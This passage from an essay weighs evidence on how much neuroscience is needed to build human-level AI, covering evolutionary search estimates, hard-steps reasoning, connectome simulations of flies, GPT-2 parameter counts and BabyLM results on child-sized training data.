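Engineers who skip the growth process still have to find a design that works. The computer scientist Eric Baum thinks the genome is compact because evolution did an enormous amount of computation to make it so. Palermo (2020), in *Book Review*, quotes his reasoning from *What Is Thought?* (2004). There are about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits (Baum's figure of 10³³ is too high), and Baum estimated that evolution went through about 10³⁵ creatures on the way to humans. If each creature had tested one program, a blind search could have covered programs of up to about 116 bits. But Baum put the program in human DNA at 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes.

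Evolution must therefore have searched far more efficiently. Baum imagines a method that finds the best program of *n* bits in *n*⁴ attempts. For 80 million bits, it would need about 4 × 10³¹ attempts, which is within the number of creatures he estimates. The exponent of four is only an illustration.

Part of the efficiency comes from keeping partial improvements, like the thief who learns how many bits are correct. Baum thinks evolution also became better at searching as it discovered genes that act as meaningful units. *Project to Build Programs that Understand* (Baum, 2009) gives the example of a limb. Muscles attach to whatever bones are there, nerves grow towards muscles, and blood vessels grow towards cells that lack oxygen, without the genome specifying each part separately. A mutation that lengthens a bone therefore needs no matching mutations elsewhere, so more mutations lead to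 a working animal. In the book, Baum lists enlarging the brain as another change that evolution could make in one meaningful step.

This reasoning makes Baum pessimistic about engineers' prospects. He considers it hopeless either to simulate evolution or to write the program by hand. For evolution he now cites a figure of 10⁴⁴ creatures, each of which interacted with a world that would also take a lot of computation to simulate. As for writing the program by hand, finding a very compact program that fits a body of data is typically NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. The mind also seems to contain many ingenious modules, each of which would take at least a doctoral thesis to work out, and compact code may be inherently hard to understand. His own project was to have people divide problems into small parts and let a computer search for the code for each part.

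NP-hardness is a weaker obstacle than it sounds, because it concerns the hardest cases and an engineer can accept a program that isn't the shortest possible. But Baum insists on compactness because a program much shorter than the experience it fits must have captured real regularities, so it should also work in new situations. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory reports a similar idea of Zador's, that the genome's limited capacity may be what makes people smart. The compression experiments by Shuvaev and colleagues only partly supported this idea, because the compressed networks started with more skill but did not always learn new things faster.

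If Baum is right about how much computation evolution's search took, a compact genome is a reason to do more neuroscience. Hsu points out that most estimates of the computing power needed for AI cover simulating a brain but not evolving one. He thinks the best hope is to "cheat" by copying what evolution has already found. Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion because he expected little inborn design to copy.

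The short timescale does limit how many attempts evolution made on the human line. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) puts the human population before agriculture at fewer than ten million. Over 80,000 generations, that is fewer than a trillion individuals, a negligible fraction of Baum's 10³⁵. Starting from an ape, evolution therefore needed relatively few attempts to find whatever the human line added. Unless human ancestors were extraordinarily lucky, the addition was easy to find.

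### Whether intelligence was easy to evolve

Hans Moravec and David Chalmers have argued that since unguided evolution produced human intelligence, engineers can probably produce it too. Shulman and Bostrom separate two versions of this argument. In one, engineers simulate evolution on fast computers. In the other, evolution's success shows that the problem is not very difficult, whatever method engineers use.

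Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computation it would take to simulate evolution by counting the neurons in animals. They assumed 10¹⁹ insects with 100,000 neurons each, which makes 10²⁴, and multiplied by ten to include other animals. Simulating a billion years of these nervous systems in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how detailed the model neurons are. (The assumptions they list give about 10³⁴ at the low end.) The fastest supercomputer at the time performed 10¹⁶. Engineers could need far less computation if they selected only for intelligence, since natural selection also acted on immune systems and many other traits. But Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would reduce the computation by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵.

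The version about difficulty avoids these numbers but needs two other premises. One is that a problem evolution can solve without great luck is not extremely difficult for engineers. Shulman and Bostrom stress that this requires separate evidence about what engineers can do. The other premise is that evolution did not need great luck to produce human intelligence, and our own existence is weak evidence for that. Suppose that intelligence arises on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. Everyone who ever considers the question will still live on a planet where it arose. If E is the observation that one's own species evolved intelligence, then

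P(E | intelligence is easy to evolve) ÷ P(E | intelligence is hard to evolve) = 1 ÷ 1 = 1,

so E does not favour either hypothesis.

This calculation treats us as a random sample of the intelligent observers who exist. Some philosophers add the self-indication assumption, the rule that our existence favours hypotheses on which there are more observers. If intelligence is easy to evolve, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets with observers like us, so the rule multiplies the odds of the easy hypothesis by the same factor, which hardly any scientific evidence could outweigh. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that people may object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no evidence, so they also consider what follows without the rule.

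Animals outside the human line are then important evidence, because we could have existed without them. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses still evolved good memories and tool use, and crows and elephants did so on their own branches. These abilities were probably not extremely hard to evolve once nervous systems existed. But animal brains may work in ways that evolution could not have extended to human-level intelligence, and all these animals inherited neurons from a common ancestor whose evolution may have required a lot of luck.

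The timing of evolution provides further evidence, which Robin Hanson explains with an analogy. Someone has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Few people succeed, but among those who do, the three hardest locks take about the same time, roughly a quarter of an hour each. Even a lock that normally takes a million years would take about that long in a successful attempt, so the times don't show how hard the hardest locks are. The time left at the end of the hour does hint at how many hard locks there are, since it would usually be short if there were many.

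On Earth, intelligence appeared about 4.4 billion years into a habitable period of roughly 5.5 billion. In this model, a hard step is one that would normally take longer than the whole habitable period. If evolution needed *n* such steps, one after another, the chance that a planet that completed them all would do so as early as Earth did is (4.4/5.5)ⁿ. That is 21 per cent for seven steps and practically zero for a hundred. Seven steps spread over 5.5 billion years would average fewer than 0.01 per six million years. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that at most one hard step has occurred since the split from chimpanzees.

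This argument uses the short timescale better than Bostrom's original inference about information, because it does not depend on how many bits selection can add per generation. It suggests that turning an ape brain into a human one probably did not take a long series of extraordinary accidents. But an innovation that normally takes evolution a hundred million years would not count as hard in this model, and it could still be hard for engineers, who have far less time and no ape brain to start from.

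### Copying the function of a circuit

Byrnes is optimistic about building intelligence even though he doubts that anyone will fully understand the brain soon. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* (AGI is artificial general intelligence), he describes a circuit of 37 logic gates that Adrian Thompson evolved on a chip in 1996. It did something that seemed impossible with so few parts, partly by exploiting electrical side effects, and it behaved differently on supposedly identical chips. Byrnes expects evolution to have used neurons in equally strange ways. He cites a group of about thirty neurons in the digestive system of lobsters and crabs. Researchers have mapped its connections and studied it for decades but still cannot fully explain how it works.

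Those neurons produce a rhythm, however, and a programmer can do that with one line of code. Byrnes thinks that whenever a circuit does something useful, people can work out what that is and write their own code to do it. He is most confident about the neocortex, which he thinks learns to predict events and to choose actions that bring rewards. Any trick it uses must improve its predictions or choices, so it should be explainable in those terms. He even expects the main principles of human intelligence to be easier to discover than those of a microscopic worm with 100 neurons. Engineers know which human abilities they want to reproduce, but any detail of the worm's neurons could be an accident or an adaptation to some rare situation.

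This answers Myers and Hiesinger well, because engineers can ignore most of the biology if they only need to reproduce what it achieves. It is less convincing against Baum, because knowing the goal does not always mean knowing how to reach it. The rules of Go define winning exactly, but programmers needed decades to beat the best players. Byrnes admits that the neocortex uses some techniques nobody understands yet, and he calls his forecast of a few decades a gut feeling.

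He is also less confident about the hypothalamus and brainstem. An instinct that helped human ancestors in 500 kinds of situations and harmed them in 499 others could have evolved because it was useful on average, but nobody could give a simple account of what it computes or why.

### Which knowledge is missing

If Byrnes is right, people building brain-like AI need to know the cortex's learning rules, its initial architecture and perhaps some of its training signals. Bostrom worried most about the architecture and thought scientists would soon know the learning rules. He was too optimistic about the biology, since neuroscientists still disagree about how the cortex determines which connections to change after an error. If the cortex is uniform, as Byrnes argues in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, researchers would at least not have to start over in each area.

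Marblestone thinks researchers have neglected the training signals. In *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, published in Asterisk, he recalls proposing in 2016 that evolution built many highly specific cost functions, measures of error or success that guide learning. Different cost functions might train different parts of the cortex, so that an animal learns exactly what it needs. If he is right, an engineer could copy the cortex's learning rule perfectly and still get a system that learns the wrong things.

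Some inborn signals would not be worth copying. For example, an engineer could leave out the circuit Byrnes mentions that makes mice more aggressive after they win fights.

Zador puts more weight on the inborn structure that humans share with other animals. He thinks human reason and language may be a small addition to a brain like a mouse's. If so, the most useful discoveries would be the wiring that lets a young animal function almost at once and the rules by which genes produce that wiring.

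| What is missing | Neuroscience it would require | How useful animal research would be |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rules | Recordings of synapses as they change during learning, perhaps in only a few cortical areas | Very useful if mammals share the same rules |
| Training signals (Marblestone) | A map of the cells that send signals to the cortex from below, and experiments on what activates them | Useful for old drives, less so for human social instincts |
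| Inborn structure (Zador) | Wiring diagrams of young brains, and the developmental rules that produce them | Very useful, since most of this structure is older than the human line |
| Growth process (Hiesinger) | A model of brain development that is detailed enough to run | Useful for general principles |
| Many ingenious modules (Baum and Hsu) | Detailed copying of the human brain, or of as many of its modules as possible | Limited for modules that only humans have |

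The training signals are probably the least known of the three things on Byrnes's list. Researchers have a few well-studied candidates for the learning rules and have mapped the main cortical areas and many of the connections between them, but nobody has a complete list of the training signals even for a mouse. The training signals may also be the easiest to replace, because an engineer can invent one, such as points for winning a game, without knowing which ones the brain uses.

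Social instincts may be an exception. Byrnes believes that many of them evolved between rats and humans and that they will be harder to understand than the neocortex. He thinks that engineers could build a general intelligence without them but that understanding them would be very helpful for making such a system safe.

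## What artificial intelligence since 1998 shows about the argument

Since Bostrom wrote, some teams have spent two decades copying nervous systems in detail, while others have built general learning systems with little help from neuroscience. Their results can be compared with what he expected.

### Bostrom's forecast and its outcome

In 1997 Bostrom guessed that by about 2012 neuroscientists would understand enough of the brain's basic principles for programmers to use them. The guess was too optimistic. In the interview with Patel, Marblestone says that nobody knows whether the cortex uses something like backpropagation, or what it is learning to predict if it does.

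Bostrom estimated the computing power of a human brain at between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second, and expected supercomputers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008. IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed it by October 2005, but Bostrom noted in a postscript that month that there had been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI.

He had two doubts about backpropagation. He thought that training time rose dramatically with the number of neurons, and that the method needed a correct value for every output, which seemed available only for well-defined tasks. For a modern language model, the work of training is roughly

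operations ≈ 6 × weights × words read,

where the weights are the adjustable strengths of the connections. (Strictly, the models read fragments of words.) A network with ten times as many weights therefore needs about ten times as much work per word, which is expensive but manageable. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK*, networks had three layers in the 1990s and grew to dozens or hundreds in the 2010s, once computer scientists learned to run many of the calculations at the same time. In 2012, the year of Bostrom's forecast, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won a major image-recognition contest with a network of 650,000 units that they had trained by backpropagation.

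Language models avoid the second difficulty by learning to predict the next word of a text. The text contains the correct answer, so nobody has to supply it.

### Projects that copied nervous systems

The Blue Brain project began in Switzerland in 2005, with IBM as a partner. According to Bostrom's postscript, it aimed to build an accurate software replica of one column of neocortex, with 10,000 neurons and 10 to 100 million synapses, within two to three years. The work took longer, and in 2015 Henry Markram and colleagues published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons from the touch cortex of a young rat. It reproduced several patterns of activity recorded in real tissue but left out the lasting changes in synapses that learning depends on.

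Markram also launched the Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023 and cost about €600 million. Its best-known early goal was to simulate a whole human brain within a decade. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its narrow focus and its management. The project then changed its leadership and put more effort into brain atlases and shared computing tools, and it ended without simulating a whole human brain.

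These results are weak evidence for or against Bostrom's route, because both projects aimed for much more biological detail than he thought necessary. By his calculation, simulating a whole brain at Blue Brain's level of detail would take 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, 200 times his upper estimate.

Other researchers have mapped connectomes, complete diagrams of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. In 2024, a consortium published the connectome of a female fruit fly's brain, which has 139,255 neurons. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map* (Januszewski and Jain, September 2026) announced a map of a male's brain and nerve cord, with about 166,700 neurons in total. The project took ten years and required 44 person-years of manual proofreading, according to 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞* (2026). At the same rate per neuron, proofreading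 a human brain would take about 23 million person-years. Better software should reduce this greatly, and if the cortex is uniform, engineers would need only a small sample of it.

A connectome does not show how strongly or how quickly neurons affect one another, so a simulation has to fill in those values. In March 2026 Eon Systems presented a simulated fly that walks and grooms itself, controlled by a model of the fly brain's 139,255 neurons and some 50 million synapses. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) points out that this fly cannot form memories, because the model has no rules for changing its synapses. If the wiring diagram does produce the behaviour, the simulation supports Zador's view that much animal behaviour comes from inherited wiring, at least in insects.

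Realistic movement in a simulated animal is weak evidence that a wiring diagram produced it. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected a worm's wiring diagram to a simulated fly's body. They trained an artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements, and the fly walked very realistically, although worms have no legs. The trained network must have supplied what the worm's wiring lacked. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) found similar problems in the popular demonstrations that followed the release of the male fly's wiring diagram. Most of those he could check had no complete loop from sensation to movement, and the fly in his title had learned one track of the video game and could not play others.

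A better test is whether a model predicts the activity of neurons it was not fitted to. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026) describes a network that Mason McGill and colleagues built with the wiring of the fly's visual system and trained to detect moving objects in videos. Its predictions of individual neurons' activity agreed with recordings from living flies. In November 2026 the team presented a larger model that connects the nerve cord to each of 96 leg muscles. When they prompted the simulated fly to turn, neurons that carry commands from the brain became active in a pattern similar to that in real flies.

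This is progress in understanding flies, but it has not yet produced a system that learns as flexibly as a mammal, let alone a person.

### General learning systems

The AI systems that now have many human-level abilities use a few old ideas from neuroscience. Quanta Magazine traces the artificial neuron to a 1943 paper by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, and learning by adjusting connections to Donald Hebb's work of 1949. Networks that recognise images also use a simplified version of the visual pathway that Hubel and Wiesel found in cats, in which successive layers respond to increasingly complex features. Backpropagation did not come directly from neuroscience. All these ideas predate 1998, so this way of building AI did not need the fifteen years of further neuroscience that Bostrom expected.

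The results go well beyond what he had seen. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) lists gold-medal performance at the world finals in competitive programming, computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid mechanics, and a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The neuroscientist Srikanth Ramaswamy says in the Quanta Magazine article that artificial networks have no way to reason like a human brain. They may well reason differently, but it is no longer plausible that they need more biological detail to solve hard problems.

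Kelly and colleagues then tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try. They averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to answer four related versions of a question correctly on every one of several tries. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less there than with text. The team kept only questions whose original version at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so the set was harder for AI than a random selection would be.

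*HumanSightBench* (2026) reports the same weakness. Eight models failed 16 per cent of 2,876 visual questions on every attempt, including 62 per cent of the counting questions. These results predate the addition of GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models of late 2026.

*FlowBench* (2026) includes questions about how many objects lie within a certain distance and whether an object is near enough to count. GPT-6 Astra, which has no built-in module for geometry, got 86 per cent of these right, while people got 71 per cent. This is a counterexample to the idea that people see better because evolution gave them special machinery for vision, although the comparison is only approximate because people and models answered different subsets of the questions. Models' poor counting could come from missing inborn structure or from training that relies more on text than on pictures, and none of these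 tests can show which.

### A short program with many weights

These systems show that a short program with a general learning rule can acquire many abilities without content-specific wiring. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is small enough to work through. Most of its weights are in repeated layers. A layer of width *d* has 4*d*² weights for deciding which earlier words matter, and 8*d*² for processing the result. With *L* layers and a vocabulary of *V* word fragments, the total is roughly

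weights ≈ 12*Ld*² + *Vd*.

The smallest version has 12 layers, a width of 768 and about 50,000 word fragments, which gives 124 million weights. The largest has 48 layers and a width of 1,600, which gives nearly 1.6 billion. A programmer can turn one into the other by changing three numbers, which set the number of layers, the width and the number of parallel parts in each layer. This is the artificial equivalent of how Hawkins proposes the cortex grew, by copying a circuit.

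Andrej Karpathy's program nanoGPT, which reproduces the smallest version of GPT-2, has about 300 lines of code for the network and 300 for training it. At 60 characters a line, the program is 36 kilobytes long. The learned weights, at 32 bits each, take up about 500 megabytes, or about 14,000 times as much space. None of the 600 lines contains a rule of grammar or a fact about the world, whereas the staff of CYC entered some 30 million assertions.

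The 36 kilobytes exclude the software libraries that the program calls on, much as a genome excludes the laws of chemistry. Companies that train the largest models use far more code, much of it to coordinate thousands of chips. The program's length also does not reflect the decades of research it took to find the design.

### What this does not show about the brain

A short program can learn grammar, but the brain may learn it differently, with more inborn help. Language models learn from text that people wrote. If people have an inborn grammar, it has influenced nearly every sentence in that text, and a model can learn its effects without having the grammar built in. The same applies to reasoning and common sense. The models start from a record of what human brains have already worked out, which evolution did not have.

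Language model developers also did not follow Bostrom's bottom-up route. Their models do not copy the brain's learning rules or initial structure, and they learn mostly from text. The models' success makes his conclusion less important for engineers, who found another way to build capable AI, but it does not test his claim about how much neuroscience the bottom-up route requires.

Large language models also learn from far more words than children do. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, say that developers typically train large models on trillions of words, while children process sentences much as adults do by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million. One trillion words is 20,000 times as many. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023) cites a lower range for children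 of two to seven million words a year, or 10 to 35 million by the age of five.

### Language models trained on child-sized data

The BabyLM challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, is the closest thing to a controlled test. Entrants train a language model on at most 10 million words in one track and 100 million in another. In the organisers' collection for the larger track, 29 million words come from recorded conversations with children and 26 million from children's stories. Most of the rest comes from film subtitles, simple encyclopaedia articles and adult dialogue.

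The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent. GPT-BERT, the best model in Bazin and colleagues' comparison of the main results, learns both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones.

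| Learner | Words read or heard | BLiMP score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 100 million | 75 |
| GPT-BERT | 10 million | 81 |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 86 |
| Individual adults | about 50 million by age five | nearly 90 |
| Adults' pooled answers | – | 96 |

A general learner can therefore learn most of this grammar from about as many words as a child encounters. Wilcox and colleagues (2025), who organise the challenge, reach a similar conclusion but add that the models do not yet learn by mechanisms that people plausibly use.

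The models do much worse on constructions that linguists cite as evidence for innate grammar. To turn "The girl who is singing is happy" into a question, a speaker must move the second *is*, not the first, because the second belongs to the main clause. Children learn this reliably. On a test of such constructions, GPT-2 scored 65 per cent after training on 10 million words, but it hardly beat chance on forming questions and did no better on them after 50 million. The test used GPT-2 rather than the stronger GPT-BERT, so it may underestimate what a general learner can do. Bazin and colleagues conclude that these models have neither refuted nor confirmed the argument for innate grammar.

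The comparison favours the models in some ways. A child hears each sentence once, while most of the models went through their text between three and ten times, and much of that text was written rather than spoken. But the child has the advantage of seeing, touching and taking part in conversations. Adding pictures has not helped the models so far. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the only third-round entry trained on text and images did worse than the organisers' own models. In the 100-million-word track, no entry beat GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner.

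For the fourth round, in 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new track for English, Dutch and Chinese. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the track's best grammar scores on 6 May were 80.75 per cent for English, with about 100 million words, and 81.7 per cent for Dutch and 78.6 per cent for Chinese, with 50 million each. These mid-round scores, from tests that differ between languages, do not indicate that the gap with people has closed.

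### Two explanations of the data gap

One explanation is that children have inborn structure or training signals that the models lack. A learner's design matters more when data are scarce. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) argues that a model trained on only as many words as a child receives mostly reflects the biases of its design. The first BabyLM round supports this, since *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) attributes the most consistent gains to changes in architecture, training objectives and data preparation.

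The missing signals might be the specific ones that Marblestone proposes, which he thinks become active at different stages of development. He also suggests that the cortex may learn to predict any part of its input from any other part, not just what comes next. GPT-BERT's advantage over GPT-2 fits this suggestion, although the two models differ in other ways. But filling in missing words, as GPT-BERT does in training, is a general task with no grammar built into it, so even if the models lack something inborn in humans, it need not be content-specific.

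The other explanation is that children and AI developers balance data and computation differently. A developer can easily collect more text, and a model usually learns more from new text than from another pass through the old. A child cannot get a thousand times as many words, but has a very powerful brain to process each one. By Bostrom's estimates of the brain's computing power, a child who hears 50 million words in five years (about 160 million seconds) performs between 3 × 10¹⁴ and 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per word. The organisers' GPT-BERT for the larger track has 120 million weights and reads its text ten times, so by the formula for training it uses about 7 × 10⁹ operations per word. The child uses at least 40,000 times as many. Most of the child's operations serve vision, movement and other functions, but if only one per cent concerned language, the child would still use more than 400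 times as much computation per word.

The BabyLM results do not show whether more computation would close the gap. Charpentier and colleagues report that models trained with more passes through the data did better in 2024. In 2025, after the organisers limited entrants to about ten passes, they found no strong relationship between computation and scores in the two text-only tracks. But all the entries used far less computation than a brain does.

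A more decisive experiment would keep the text at 50 million words and increase the computation several thousandfold. If the models then learned to form questions as children do, the balance of data and computation would explain much of the gap. If they still failed, and a new training signal or a different architecture solved the problem, the first explanation would be more likely. The challenge's limit on passes through the text rules out the simplest version of this experiment, although entrants could still use much larger networks.
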